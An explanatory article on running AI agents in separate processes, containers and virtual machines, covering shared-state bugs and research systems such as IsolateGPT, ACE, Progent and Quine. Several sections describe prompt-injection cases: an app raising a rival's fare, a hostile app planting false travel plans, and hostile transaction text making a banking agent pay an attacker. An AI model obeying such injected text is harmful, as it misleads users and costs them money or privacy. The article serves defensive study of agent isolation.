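# Running AI agents in separate processes and containers: removing shared memory, limiting resources and passing structured messages

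## What AI agents share when they run together, and what a process or container separates

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a shell, files or a browser. Many systems now run several agents, sometimes as many as a hundred, on the same job at once. Developers can run all the agents inside one program, where they share its memory, or give each agent its own process or container and let it reach the others only through messages. Operating systems have kept ordinary programs apart since time-sharing, when several programs first had to use one machine. Separating agents is a newer and less settled practice, partly because an agent keeps much of its working state as text.

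Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. When an event arrives, such as a message from a user, the harness (the ordinary program around the model) gathers the chat history, any stored notes and the descriptions of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

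An agent's context is all the text the model has before it at a given step. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that the harness normally only adds to this text. So if an agent reads a value and another agent then changes it, the old value stays in the first agent's context, and the model keeps treating it as true until the agent reads the value again or the harness notifies it of the change.

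### What agents in one program can share

Two agents in one program typically run as threads, which are separate lines of execution inside the same running program. They can share six things:

- Objects in memory. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, gives agents that run in parallel a common store called the session state. The guide Agent Development Kit's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* advises developers to have each agent write under a different key, because otherwise the result can depend on which agent happens to write last.
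- The model's context. A harness can pass one growing text from agent to agent, or collect the output of many tools and users in it. The model may then take a sentence in one tool's output for an instruction, which is called prompt injection, and act on it while doing someone else's task.
- A stored memory, meaning notes that outlast a session. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep theirs in text files. A false or malicious line that gets into those files can steer the agent days later. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, count shared memory among the high-risk surfaces of multi-agent systems for this reason.
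- Files, including the code or documents the agents are working on.
- Credentials: the keys and passwords with which agents call the model, send mail or change settings in other services.
- The server that runs the model. Every context passes through it, and agents that use the same account also draw on the same usage allowance.

### How a shared record goes wrong

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget record that holds 100. Each one reads the record, checks that its purchase fits, buys, and writes back what is left.

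| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | spends 60, writes 40 | | 40 |
| 4 | | spends 50, writes 50 | 50 |

The agents have spent 110 from a budget of 100, and the record shows 50 still available. Both subtracted correctly, but the balance Agent B had read was out of date by the time it wrote its result, so its write erased A's purchase from the record. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the second would have found too little money and stopped.

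Database researchers call this a lost update. The 1995 paper *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* defines it as the sequence `r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[x] … c1`. Transaction 1 reads item x, transaction 2 writes it, and transaction 1 then writes it based on its old reading and commits, making its change final. In the paper's example, x starts at 100, one transaction adds 20 and the other adds 30, and x ends at 130 instead of 150. In the budget table, agent B is transaction 1.

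An agent's model thinks between reading data and writing it, so the gap between the two is much longer than in an ordinary program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put thinking time at seconds to minutes and running a tool at milliseconds, so other agents have far longer to change what the first one has read. They describe two coding agents that start from the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and whichever saves later overwrites the other's work without any error message. To measure how much damage collisions can do, Lyu and colleagues chose ten workloads in which agents get in each other's way. Agents without any coordination passed 13% of trials. This figure does not measure how often agents collide in everyday work.

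Databases have two standard remedies that leave the record shared. A lock makes agent B wait until agent A has finished. A version check lets both go ahead, but rejects a write from an agent that read an older version; *S-Bus* (2026) applies this check to text that agents edit together. Both remedies are less effective when the model is slow. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and led to 0.81 deadlocks (agents waiting for each other's locks) per trial. Version checking was slower than running them one at a time, because a rejected agent had to redo minutes of work, and it used 1.83 times the tokens, the units of text in which models are billed. Their own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when a value it has read changes, and the model repairs only the steps that depended on that value. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as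 one agent at a time and came within 5% of its correctness, so shared state is workable with the right controls.

### Giving the record an owner

The other option is to stop sharing the record. One process owns it, and the agents send requests to that process. A sends "spend 60" and B sends "spend 50". The owner handles one request at a time. It compares 60 with 100, subtracts, stores 40 and approves A's purchase. Then it compares 50 with 40 and refuses B's. B's context may still contain the figure 100, but B can no longer overspend because of it. No agent holds a lock for minutes, since each model finishes its reasoning before its request is sent.

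The separate process would help little if it accepted only the requests "tell me the balance" and "set the balance to 50", because the two agents could still repeat the steps in the table by sending messages. The owner has to check the balance and subtract from it while handling a single request. Some work, such as rewriting code that other agents are using, is hard to reduce to a request of that kind.

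In message passing, programs affect each other only by sending data, and the receiver's code determines what happens to that data. Developers define the fields of a structured message, such as an account and an amount, and their data types in advance, so a program can check the message before delivery.

*A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building entire systems from a single kind of object, called an actor. In the actor model, each actor has state that no other actor can read or change. When it receives a message, it can send messages, create new actors, and set how it will respond to the next message. It is impossible to tell from outside whether an actor is a list, a table, a function or a process. The model does not guarantee that messages arrive in the order actors send them. The budget limit still holds if B's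 request arrives first, because the owner approves B's 50 and then refuses A's 60.

Other jobs are more sensitive to timing. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends out a correction, and a third starts on the plan before the correction reaches it. Other agents can also change an agent's mailbox while that agent is reasoning.

### From threads to virtual machines

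Message passing is only a convention if the agents can still reach each other's memory and files. The table shows what two agents on one host share as the boundary between them gets stronger. Its last row covers the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network access.

| | Two threads | Two processes of one user | Two containers | Two sandboxes with their own user-space kernel | Two virtual machines |
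|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in memory | shared | separate | separate | separate | separate |
| Files | shared | shared | separate, unless both get the same folder | as for containers | as for containers |
| Credentials | shared | shared | separate, unless both get the same key | as for containers | as for containers |
| Host's kernel | direct access | direct access | direct access | access through a second kernel | access through a virtual machine monitor |

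According to the Linux manual page *pthreads(7)*, the threads of a process share its global memory, open files, current directory and user identity, while each thread has its own stack for temporary variables. When agents run as threads in the same process, one agent's code can therefore accidentally overwrite another agent's data.

A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot read or write unless the operating system allows it. Two agents in separate processes therefore don't share objects in memory, and have to exchange data through an explicit channel such as a pipe, a file or a network connection. Both processes can still open the same user's files, including any saved passwords in them. The Linux kernel documentation's page *Yama* explains that under Linux's classic settings, a process can also attach itself to most other processes of the same user,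 as a debugger does, and examine their memory. A stricter setting restricts this to a process's own descendants. Without that setting, separate processes protect agents from each other's mistakes but give much less protection from an agent that runs hostile code.

A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has its own view of files, the network and other processes. Linux builds that view from namespaces. As the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines it, a namespace makes a system-wide resource look like a private copy to the processes inside it. Separate namespaces cover mounted files, process numbers, network devices and user identities, among others. Container software often adds cgroup limits on memory and processor time, and a system-call filter, which is a small program that the kernel runs on each request from a process to allow or refuse it. Containers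 also keep agents from sharing files and credentials, provided that the operator does not give both agents the same folder or key.

A sandbox is any enclosure that restricts what a program can reach, and a container is one kind. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" because it only reduces the part of the kernel that a program can reach.

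The weakness of containers is that they share a kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. The gVisor sandbox places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host. Its developers argue that an attacker would have to break both kernels to get out. The second kernel intercepts the agent's system calls, which slows the agent somewhat.

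A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, notes that hostile code inside a virtual machine would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine, before reaching the host. Full virtual machines need reserved memory and take time to start. Lightweight ones, such as Amazon's Firecracker, start fast enough for every job to have its own, and the agent-hosting services E2B and Vercel Sandbox rely on them.

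A virtual machine may not always be the safer choice. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that much depends on the machine's supporting code, which can be complex and have its own flaws. gVisor's developers have an interest in defending their product, but they concede that it does not generally stop attacks through the hardware either. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes another leak, which does not depend on kernel bugs. Sandboxes started from the same image can read the same stored layers, and the timing of those reads can reveal information from one sandbox to another.

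A process removes one item from the list of things agents share, and a container removes two more. User-space kernels and virtual machines don't remove any others, but they make it harder for hostile code to regain access to what the container removed. For agents that make mistakes but aren't hostile, like the two with the budget, a container separates about as much as a virtual machine does.

Isolating agents on the host does not prevent conflicts between them in outside services. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers. Agent A had to find and repair services running a faulty software image. Agent B had to prepare a trial release of one of those services with the same image as the original. B read the image before A repaired it, and A listed the services before B's trial release existed. Both agents reported success, but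 the cluster was left with a trial release built on the faulty image. The agents had private contexts and wrote to different objects. Putting each in its own virtual machine would not have prevented this, because both held credentials for the same cluster.

*Tracekit Box* keeps the real credential outside the virtual machine. The agent gets a placeholder, which a program on the host replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved addresses. This makes the credential hard to steal, but the agent can still do damage through the actions it permits.

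### Separating the machine and separating the context

The boundaries in the table separate the agents' machine state (memory, files and processes). An agent's context is text that the harness assembles, and a system can separate agents' contexts without separating their machine state, or the reverse.

In Google's Agent Development Kit, parallel agents have separate contexts but share machine state. Each agent gets its own branch of the conversation history, but all of them read and write the same session state. Two agents could therefore lose the budget update as shown in the table, even though their histories are private. For agents that need to exchange data, the kit's *parallel agents* page suggests a shared object with locks, an external database or a message queue, which the developer has to build.

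Nvidia's NemoClaw does the reverse. It runs an entire assistant in a container with restricted files and a filtered network, but the output of every tool inside that container still goes into one context. Pirch and colleagues examined it in May 2026 along with three other open-source assistants: OpenClaw, which works with its user's files, mail and accounts; IronClaw, a reimplementation of OpenClaw focused on security; and Nanobot, which is deliberately small. None of the four had an equivalent of process isolation for the context. Tools that run one after another leave their results in the same text, where the output of one can influence what the model does with the next. Pirch and colleagues saw no deliberate attempt to prevent this.

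They then attacked all four systems. On NemoClaw, four of the five attacks against the sandbox failed, including attempts to harvest credentials and to alter the program. All five attacks against the separation of users, skills and memory succeeded. One of these, which lets a person who can message the assistant obtain another user's data, worked on all four systems.

The attack results are weaker evidence about context than the inspection of the designs. Several of the five attacks went through log or memory files, so stricter file permissions would stop some of them without changing the context. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and most tests used a single model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, they could not steal another user's data within their token budget. They also studied single assistants that serve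 several users and tools, and left out coding agents, so the finding does not extend to every system where several agents work together.

Pirch and colleagues think an equivalent is feasible. The harness would give each tool call a small context with only the data it needs, then summarise or clean the results before passing them on through explicit inputs and outputs. Between agents, those outputs are messages that become text in the receiver's context. Jing and colleagues cite work in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages. Separate contexts limit this spread but don't prevent it, and how much gets through depends on what the messages may contain.

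## IsolateGPT: one process per app and a fixed format for messages

IsolateGPT is a research prototype of an assistant that runs apps from outside developers, such as a mail app or a booking app. Each app has its own process and its own model context, and apps can exchange data only as structured messages sent through a trusted component called the hub. Wu, Roesner and colleagues built it to find out whether an assistant can keep apps separate and still use them together (*ISOLATEGPT*, 2024). For comparison, they also built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but doesn't isolate the apps.

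### Apps in one context

An app for this kind of assistant consists of a natural-language description of what the app does and how the model should use it, and usually some addresses where the developer's service accepts calls. In the shared design, the descriptions and outputs of all the apps go into one context.

This makes apps easy to combine. To find the cheapest ride, the model can get fares from two ride-hailing apps and pick the lower one. But the model treats descriptions as instructions, and one app's instructions can affect how it handles other apps. Wu and colleagues wrote two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and put an instruction in Quick Ride to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. On VanillaGPT, the model added the $10 to the fare it showed the user, although Metro Hail had worked correctly. On IsolateGPT, both fares arrived unchanged.

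Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. In another test, the researchers installed a fiction-writing app with instructions to be imaginative and a symptom checker with instructions to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT followed both sets of instructions and mixed a diagnosis with a story. In a third test, to get an appointment, the user told a medical app about recent heart surgery, and later asked for a flight to Paris. The travel app's description called for personal information without specifying which, so the model gave the app the user's medical history.

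OpenAI's commercial platform ChatGPT Apps, launched in October 2025, also uses the shared design. Its catalogue grew from 122 apps that December to 888 by May 2026. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined the platform in *Confused ChatGPT* and found no partition between the apps in a conversation. The browser runs each app's interface in a sandbox, but the text from all the apps goes into one context, with no record of where each piece came from.

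Sharing context has an advantage, because the model can reason over every app's output at once. If a user asks one app for a flight to Tokyo and then tells the model to put the departure in a calendar, the model can take the time from the flight app's result and pass it to the calendar app. The two developers don't have to plan for this or know of each other. The model can also compare prices from a hotel app with the offers in a rewards app. Of the 888 apps, 75 rely on the shared context themselves by using a function that posts a message into the conversation, for example to have the model summarise an itinerary. Wang and colleagues believe OpenAI deliberately left out a partition to allow such combinations.

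They also tested what a hostile app could do with that function. They wrote a hostile sightseeing app and an ordinary hotel app, and used both only in their own accounts. The sightseeing app posted false information about the user's travel plans. When the user later asked for hotels, the model had the hotel app search in the wrong city. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models they tried, including GPT-5.5 Thinking, but they don't give a success rate for each model. A real attacker would also first have to get past OpenAI's app review. OpenAI received their report in March 2026 and ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, because the programme treats prompt injection as a model behaviour issue, not a platform flaw.

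### One request, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email John Doe and attach the annual report from a cloud drive. VanillaGPT's model would call the mail app and the drive app from the same context. In IsolateGPT, the hub, the mail app and the drive app each run in a separate process.

The hub contains an operator, a planner and a memory. The operator is an ordinary program that passes messages. It sends the user's request to the planner, which is a language model. The planner uses the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps to select the mail app for the job and identify the drive app as one it may need. The operator then starts a process for the mail app and, with the user's permission, sends it the request and any data it needs from the hub's memory.

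The mail app's process has its own operator, model and memory, so it is a separate agent. Its model receives the mail app's description, the data from the hub, the app's earlier conversations with the user, and a list of functions that other apps could provide. The list covers every function the platform supports, including those of apps the user hasn't installed, so the mail app can't use it to find out which apps the user has.

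The model works out that it needs a file it cannot reach. Its operator asks the hub for help, and four kinds of message follow:

| Message | Route | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a function | mail app to hub | session identifier, name of the function |
| Formats | hub to mail app | session identifier, format for the request, format for the answer |
| Request | mail app to hub to drive app | session identifier, function, request in the set format |
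| Answer | drive app to hub to mail app | session identifier, answer in the set format |

The drive app's developer defined both formats in advance. The temporary identifier replaces the drive app's name, which hides the drive app's identity from the mail app. It also stops an app from faking an exchange that the hub did not set up. The operators in the two app processes check each message against the format and drop it if it doesn't fit. The user has to consent to the call for a function, to the request and to the answer, unless an earlier permission covers them. The user must also approve the email before it goes out, because sending it is irreversible.

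The ride-hailing job works differently because neither app needs anything from the other. The hub starts an extra process that has a model but no app. This process requests a fare from each app and compares the two. Quick Ride's instruction to raise its rival's fare stays in Quick Ride's own process, which doesn't contain the rival's fare.

All of these are ordinary processes on one Linux machine. IsolateGPT adds a system-call filter that lets each process read and write only the files it needs. It also limits each process's processor time, memory and file sizes, and allows an app to contact only its own internet domain. Wu and colleagues tested the flow of data and instructions between apps, but not how well these limits contain a process.

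The hub still keeps one shared record, a memory of the user's interactions with every app, because the planner needs them to understand later requests. But the hub owns this record, as a single process owned the budget in the earlier example, and an app gets data from it only with the user's consent. In the flight test, IsolateGPT's hub also proposed to give the medical details to the travel app, but the user could refuse. After a refusal, the travel app reported that it had too little information and the user had to type in the missing details, an extra effort that Wu and colleagues consider necessary.

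### What a program can check in a message

The operators contain no language model because every message between apps passes through them. If an operator contained one, a hostile app could write a message that changed the operator's behaviour, and so gain influence over all the other apps. An ordinary program copies the text without interpreting it, so the wording of a message does not affect where the program sends it.

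Such a program can check whether a field contains a valid date, a whole number or a web address. If the format for a fare allows only a number, an app cannot add an instruction to it. But any sentence is valid in a free-text field. The operator can confirm that the field contains text, but it cannot distinguish a summary of a document from a command to the model that will read it.

Wang and colleagues explain why a smarter checker doesn't solve this. An operating system can check a message's sender, intended recipient and type without interpreting its contents. To decide whether a sentence is information or an instruction, a checker has to understand it, which in practice requires a language model. The sentence then becomes part of the checker's own context and can influence its decision. For example, a hotel app might mention that the user prefers a certain city. That could be a useful fact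 or an attempt to redirect later searches, and a fixed rule that blocked it would also block harmless remarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that separate contexts would reduce the risk on ChatGPT, but that no known technique would remove it.

A value can also have the right type and still be wrong. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of IsolateGPT on banking tasks. The user wanted to return $10 to a friend, and the hub planned to read the recent transactions and then send money. Hostile text among the transactions caused the model to send money to the attacker. IsolateGPT raised no alarm because sending money was part of the plan. In another test, a tool for reading web pages opened a page the attacker chose. That attack used only one app, so there was no message between apps to check.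 To stop attacks like these, a system would have to track where each value came from as well as its type.

IsolateGPT relies on the user to screen free text. The user can allow an exchange once, for the current session or permanently, but cannot permanently allow irreversible actions such as purchases. The hub compares each request with its own plan. If the plan did not include the mail app using the drive, for example, the permission dialog includes a warning. Wu and colleagues call this permission scheme preliminary.

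### How well the separation worked

Wu and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and published the results in 2025. Most of their 1,598 attacks came from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in tool outputs, and they added 544 that try to steal data from the assistant's own memory.

On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised them as attacks, which would have protected either system. Attempts to steal data from another app succeeded most often, at 33% to 36%.

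On IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks, or about 120, led to a permission request, always with a warning. The success of these attacks depended on the user's answer, so the 7.6% doesn't measure the same thing as the 20.2%. None of them succeeds if users refuse every request that carries a warning, though all of them might if users always agree. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, the researchers assume that users refuse, but they didn't test this with real users.

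Ji and colleagues measured IsolateGPT's false alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks, with no attacks present. IsolateGPT raised false alarms on 6.25% of the banking tasks and 32.5% of the office tasks. Across all four groups, that works out to 22 of 97 tasks. People who see warnings on more than one in five harmless tasks may well start clicking "approve" without reading the warnings.

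The two groups also disagree about whether separation makes the assistant less capable. Wu and colleagues found no loss, since both systems solved all the tasks that used one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those in which apps had to collaborate. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, using GPT-4o, completed 37.11% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 80.41% for the same model without separation.

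The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the tests with several independent apps, each app typed one letter of the alphabet and the assistant had to spell out a given string. AgentDojo's tasks are closer to real office work, and the right next step often depends on the result of an earlier one. Ji and colleagues also say that they switched off parts of the systems that needed manual configuration, so there may have been no user to approve legitimate requests. But false alarms can account for only about half of the loss, because IsolateGPT completed 42 fewer tasks and raised only 22 false alarms. The claim that separation doesn't reduce functionality therefore holds for simple, predictable tasks but not for AgentDojo's.

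### Where the extra time went

The extra time also depended on the task. Wu and colleagues report an overhead of under 30% for 75.73% of their 103 queries. However, 62 of those queries used one app or none, and separation adds little to such queries. The averages for each kind of query are more informative:

| Kind of query | Queries | VanillaGPT, mean seconds | IsolateGPT, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
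| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Several apps that collaborate | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 |

With several apps, the mean time roughly doubled. The two queries that used the most apps went from 58.0 to 126.7 seconds on average.

Very little of this extra time came from the process boundary. For queries with several independent apps, planning and retrieving data from memory accounted for almost 98% of it, about 80% in the app processes and 17% in the hub. VanillaGPT uses one model to plan the whole job, while in IsolateGPT the hub's model makes a plan and then each app's model reads the list of available functions and makes its own. The apps' code ran for only a few milliseconds on either system.

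Wu and colleagues started new processes for each query, which made IsolateGPT slower than it would be in regular use. They suggest keeping processes running, giving each app a shorter list of functions and doing some of the planning in parallel. But they granted every permission automatically in their timing tests, so the figures don't include the time a person would spend reading and answering the dialogs.

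IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of a tenth of the queries. On AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues found that it used 4,358 tokens per task, compared with 8,020 for the unseparated system, although the mean time rose from 4.98 to 13.36 seconds. They attribute the saving to smaller contexts and fewer rounds of interaction. IsolateGPT also left many more tasks unfinished, which probably contributed. So these two tests don't show whether separate contexts save tokens on tasks that the assistant completes.

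### Text from apps still reaches a planning model

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, object that IsolateGPT protects apps from each other but doesn't protect the planning. The hub's planner reads the apps' descriptions to choose between them, and the apps' output also goes to a model that helps decide what happens next. A hostile app can therefore influence the job without contacting another app.

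They demonstrated this with new versions of the two ride-hailing apps. In one attack, an app's description led the planner to leave out the competing app. In another, the text an app returned made the assistant stop before showing any fare. A third attack raised the competitor's fare in the final answer, which IsolateGPT had prevented in the original test.

In the test by Wu and colleagues, the hostile instruction affected only the model in Quick Ride's own process. Li and colleagues had Quick Ride return the instruction as part of its answer, so it reached the model that compares the fares, which has to read both answers. Li and colleagues describe this model as part of the hub, while Wu and colleagues put the comparison in a separate process without an app, but the model reads the instruction in either place.

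Wu and colleagues assume that an app store reviews descriptions before users can install the apps, so they did not set out to prevent the attack on the planner. The attacks through returned text are a more serious problem, because IsolateGPT is meant to stop a compromised app from affecting the rest of the system. A format that allowed only a number for the fare would have blocked the third attack. Such a format isn't possible for apps that return documents, emails or search results.

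Ji and colleagues found another attack route that uses two emails. When the user reads the first, its text passes from the mail app to the hub and stays in the hub's context, where it can lead the planner to include a hostile step in its next plan. When the second email triggers that step, the hub doesn't warn the user because the step matches the plan. The warnings therefore depend on the planner being reliable.

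These worked examples don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Across three benchmarks of standard attacks, Ji and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.12% on IsolateGPT, compared with 23.69% on GPT-4o without a defence. They then adapted the AgentDojo attacks to IsolateGPT's design by rewriting them to use the same tools as the user's task, or similar ones. The success rate rose from 0.48% to only 1.91%, but IsolateGPT also failed at most of the users' tasks.

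### ACE: making the plan before reading any app

Li and colleagues built ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, to keep apps from influencing the plan. It works in three stages.

In the first stage, a model reads only the user's request. If the user wants a summary of a document, the model defines two hypothetical apps, one that takes a file name and returns text and one that takes text and returns a summary. It then connects them with a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has received nothing from any installed app, so no app can have influenced the program.

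In the second stage, ACE looks for installed apps to replace the imaginary ones. A model compares one imaginary app with one installed app at a time and decides whether they match. An app's description can still sway the model toward accepting that app, but it can't make the model reject a competitor, because each comparison includes only one installed app. If the two apps name their inputs and outputs differently, the model writes a few lines of code to translate between them. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.

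Before anything runs, ACE also checks where data can go. The user labels data as, for example, financial, medical or personal, and each app has a clearance. If a plan would pass bank details to a mail app with no clearance for financial data, ACE rejects the plan.

In the third stage, the program runs in one container and each app runs in its own. A trusted process called the orchestrator relays all messages and checks their types, much as the operators do in IsolateGPT. But in ACE, the program passes results on as numbers or strings instead of giving them to a model that decides on the next step. Free text can therefore travel through ACE without anyone having to judge whether it is safe. If an app contains a model, as a summariser might, hostile text could still distort that app's result, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

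ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent. With the best combination of models, it chose the right app and ran it without an error on 75.2% of the tasks. When one model did both the planning and the matching, the figure fell to between 47.2% and 67.8%, depending on the model.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had no information about which apps were available. In one test, the user asked the assistant to find "my future flight". The planner described a hypothetical app that searches for future flights, while the installed app searched for existing reservations. The user probably wanted the reservation search, but the matching model classified the two descriptions as a mismatch. A planner with information about the installed app could have resolved the ambiguity. In another case the match was correct, but the translation code looked for the file size in the wrong place and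 the program crashed.

The matching stage is also vulnerable because it still relies on text that app developers wrote. Ji and colleagues describe a task in which ACE picked an attacker's market-analysis tool over the market-data tool the user needed, because the two appeared to do similar things. Attacks succeeded in only 0.12% of cases on the benchmark that contained the task.

ACE handles only single requests, so the user can't ask a follow-up question about a result. The user must also label data correctly, because ACE won't detect a leak of data that has the wrong label. The fixed plan rules out some jobs too. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, points out that designs of this kind cannot express a task whose steps depend on untrusted data. An ACE program can branch on a value that an app returns, but it can't carry out a request such as "do what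 my manager's email asks", because the steps are in the email.

*SPA* (2026), a newer system, tries to recover some of this flexibility. It also makes its plan first, but it works across several requests from the same user and lets one model read untrusted text. That model has no tools, receives only the input for the current step, and must answer in a format the plan sets. For instance, it could extract a delivery date from an email and pass on only the date. An attacker might still choose which date it extracts, so SPA doesn't treat the answer as clean just because it has the right format.

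### Keeping the context shared and restricting the actions

Another option is to leave all the apps in one context and control what the model can do. Progent does this by checking every tool call against a set of permissions. A rule might allow payments only to certain accounts, regardless of what the model has read.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that they almost never test isolation designs and access-control models against each other on the same benchmark. One exception is Ji and colleagues, who ran both IsolateGPT and Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With permissions written by hand, Progent completed 72.17% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as IsolateGPT, and took 3.95 seconds on average, compared with 13.36 for IsolateGPT. None of the attacks on Progent succeeded.

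Progent's result depended on rules written with considerable prior knowledge of the tasks. A company whose agents do the same few jobs every day can realistically have that knowledge, and may be better off with a shared context and strict permissions. The developer of a general assistant whose users install apps from strangers is less likely to have it. When a model wrote Progent's rules instead, the system completed 77.32% of the tasks, but 4.63% of attacks succeeded across the three benchmarks, compared with 0.12% for IsolateGPT.

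## Quine: each agent as an ordinary operating-system process

Quine, an open-source runtime released in March 2026, runs each agent as one operating-system process. Existing process tools start the agent, connect it to other agents, limit it and stop it. Quine adds much less than IsolateGPT, which also runs its apps in ordinary Linux processes but adds its own hub, message formats and permission dialogs.

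Unlike most agent software, Quine runs the whole loop that calls the model inside the agent's own process. In frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, agents are typically objects inside one process, so a crash in one can bring down the others. Coding systems such as OpenHands and SWE-agent put the shell and files in a container, but the loop runs in a controller outside it, and several agents may share that controller.

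### The mapping

Quine follows POSIX, the standard that Linux and other Unix-like systems have in common.

| Part of the agent | Counterpart in the operating system |
|---|---|
| Identity | process number |
| Task | command-line arguments |
| Material to work on | standard input |
| Result | standard output |
| Error report | standard error, and an exit status from 0 to 255 |
| State | memory, environment variables, files |
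| Creation | `fork`, which starts a new process |
| Renewal | `exec`, which restarts the program inside the same process |
| Ending | `exit` |

With a process number for each agent, an administrator can list the agents like any other programs and stop one without touching the rest.

Quine receives the task and the material through different channels and keeps them apart when it builds the model's context. The task goes into the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritize, and the material goes into the user's message. Quine's developer expects this to reduce some prompt injection but doesn't call it a guarantee. Both texts still end up in one context. An agent also writes the tasks for the agents it starts, so if it has been misled by an instruction in its material, it could pass that instruction on as a task.

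A Quine agent's three kinds of state last for different lengths of time. Memory holds the context and disappears when the process ends or renews itself. Environment variables are short named strings that survive a renewal. Files outlast the process. Two Quine agents run by the same user could still lose a budget update if they share a file. The kernel limits an agent's file access, network access and processor time only if someone configures it to.

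An agent that needs help starts another copy of Quine with its own context. The parent receives only the child's result, not its intermediate reasoning. If the child fails, the parent reads the error report and decides whether to retry, skip the job or report the failure further up.

Renewal lets an agent continue when its context is full. The agent saves a few notes, such as how many items it has found so far, and calls `exec`, which clears the context but keeps the process number, the parent, the environment variables and the open connections. So an agent halfway through a long input can continue reading from the same place.

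### Two agents joined by a pipe

Because a Quine agent behaves like any other command, a user can join two of them with a pipe, the vertical bar in this line:

`./quine "Write a record of each complaint" < mail.txt | ./quine "Sort the complaints by cause"`

Suppose each record is 1,024 bytes long. The first agent writes 12 records a minute, and the second reads them one at a time and handles 3 a minute. According to the Linux manual's *pipe(7)*, a pipe normally holds 65,536 bytes, or 64 of these records. The backlog grows by 9 records a minute, so the pipe is full after about seven minutes. The first agent's next write doesn't return until the second agent has made room. While it waits, its harness can't go on to the next step, so it makes no calls to the model. From then on, the first agent writes only 3 records a minute, the rate at which the second handles them.

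Engineers call this backpressure. It keeps the queue from growing without limit, without anyone having to program it. It has little effect on short jobs, because a full pipe holds about 16,000 tokens at roughly four bytes per token. An agent writing a two-page report can therefore finish even if nothing is reading from the pipe. If the second agent's program reads everything as fast as it arrives, the backlog builds up in that program instead, and the first agent never slows down.

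When the first agent finishes, the second reads the remaining records and then reaches end-of-file. The same thing happens if the first agent crashes, so the second might sort only some of the complaints as if they were all of them. Whoever started the pair has to check the first agent's exit status to detect a crash. If the second agent stops early, the first agent's next write triggers a signal that by default ends the first agent too, so it doesn't keep using tokens on output nobody will read.

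A pipe carries a stream of bytes without marking where one message ends and the next begins. The agents have to agree on how to end each record, for example with a line break, and nothing checks the fields as IsolateGPT's operators do. If several agents write to one pipe, Linux keeps each write of up to 4,096 bytes in one piece, but longer writes can be mixed with text from the other agents.

### What the demonstrations covered

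Quine's developer presents the tests as evidence that the design works in practice, not as benchmarks. In one test, an agent had eight turns to find the one unusual file among 1,000, far too few to open them all. It started 10 others and gave each a section of the files. Some of these started another 25 between them, for a total of 36 agents on three levels. The agents coordinated their results through the file system, so the job relied on shared files as well as separate processes.

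The other test used eight retrieval tasks, such as finding the sixth short essay about distance in a long conversation. Quine solved all eight, renewing itself 9 times with 178,000 tokens and about 12 times with 279,000. A model that received the whole conversation at once failed five of the eight according to the published total, but six according to the breakdown.

Renewal can't explain all of that difference, because three of the failures were on conversations of only 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, where Quine didn't renew itself. Reading in steps, or keeping the task apart from the material, may have helped there. Neither test compares Quine with the same agents running as objects in one program, the design it is meant to replace. The tests also don't include a hostile agent or one that exceeds its limits, so the case for containment rests on the general record of Unix processes.

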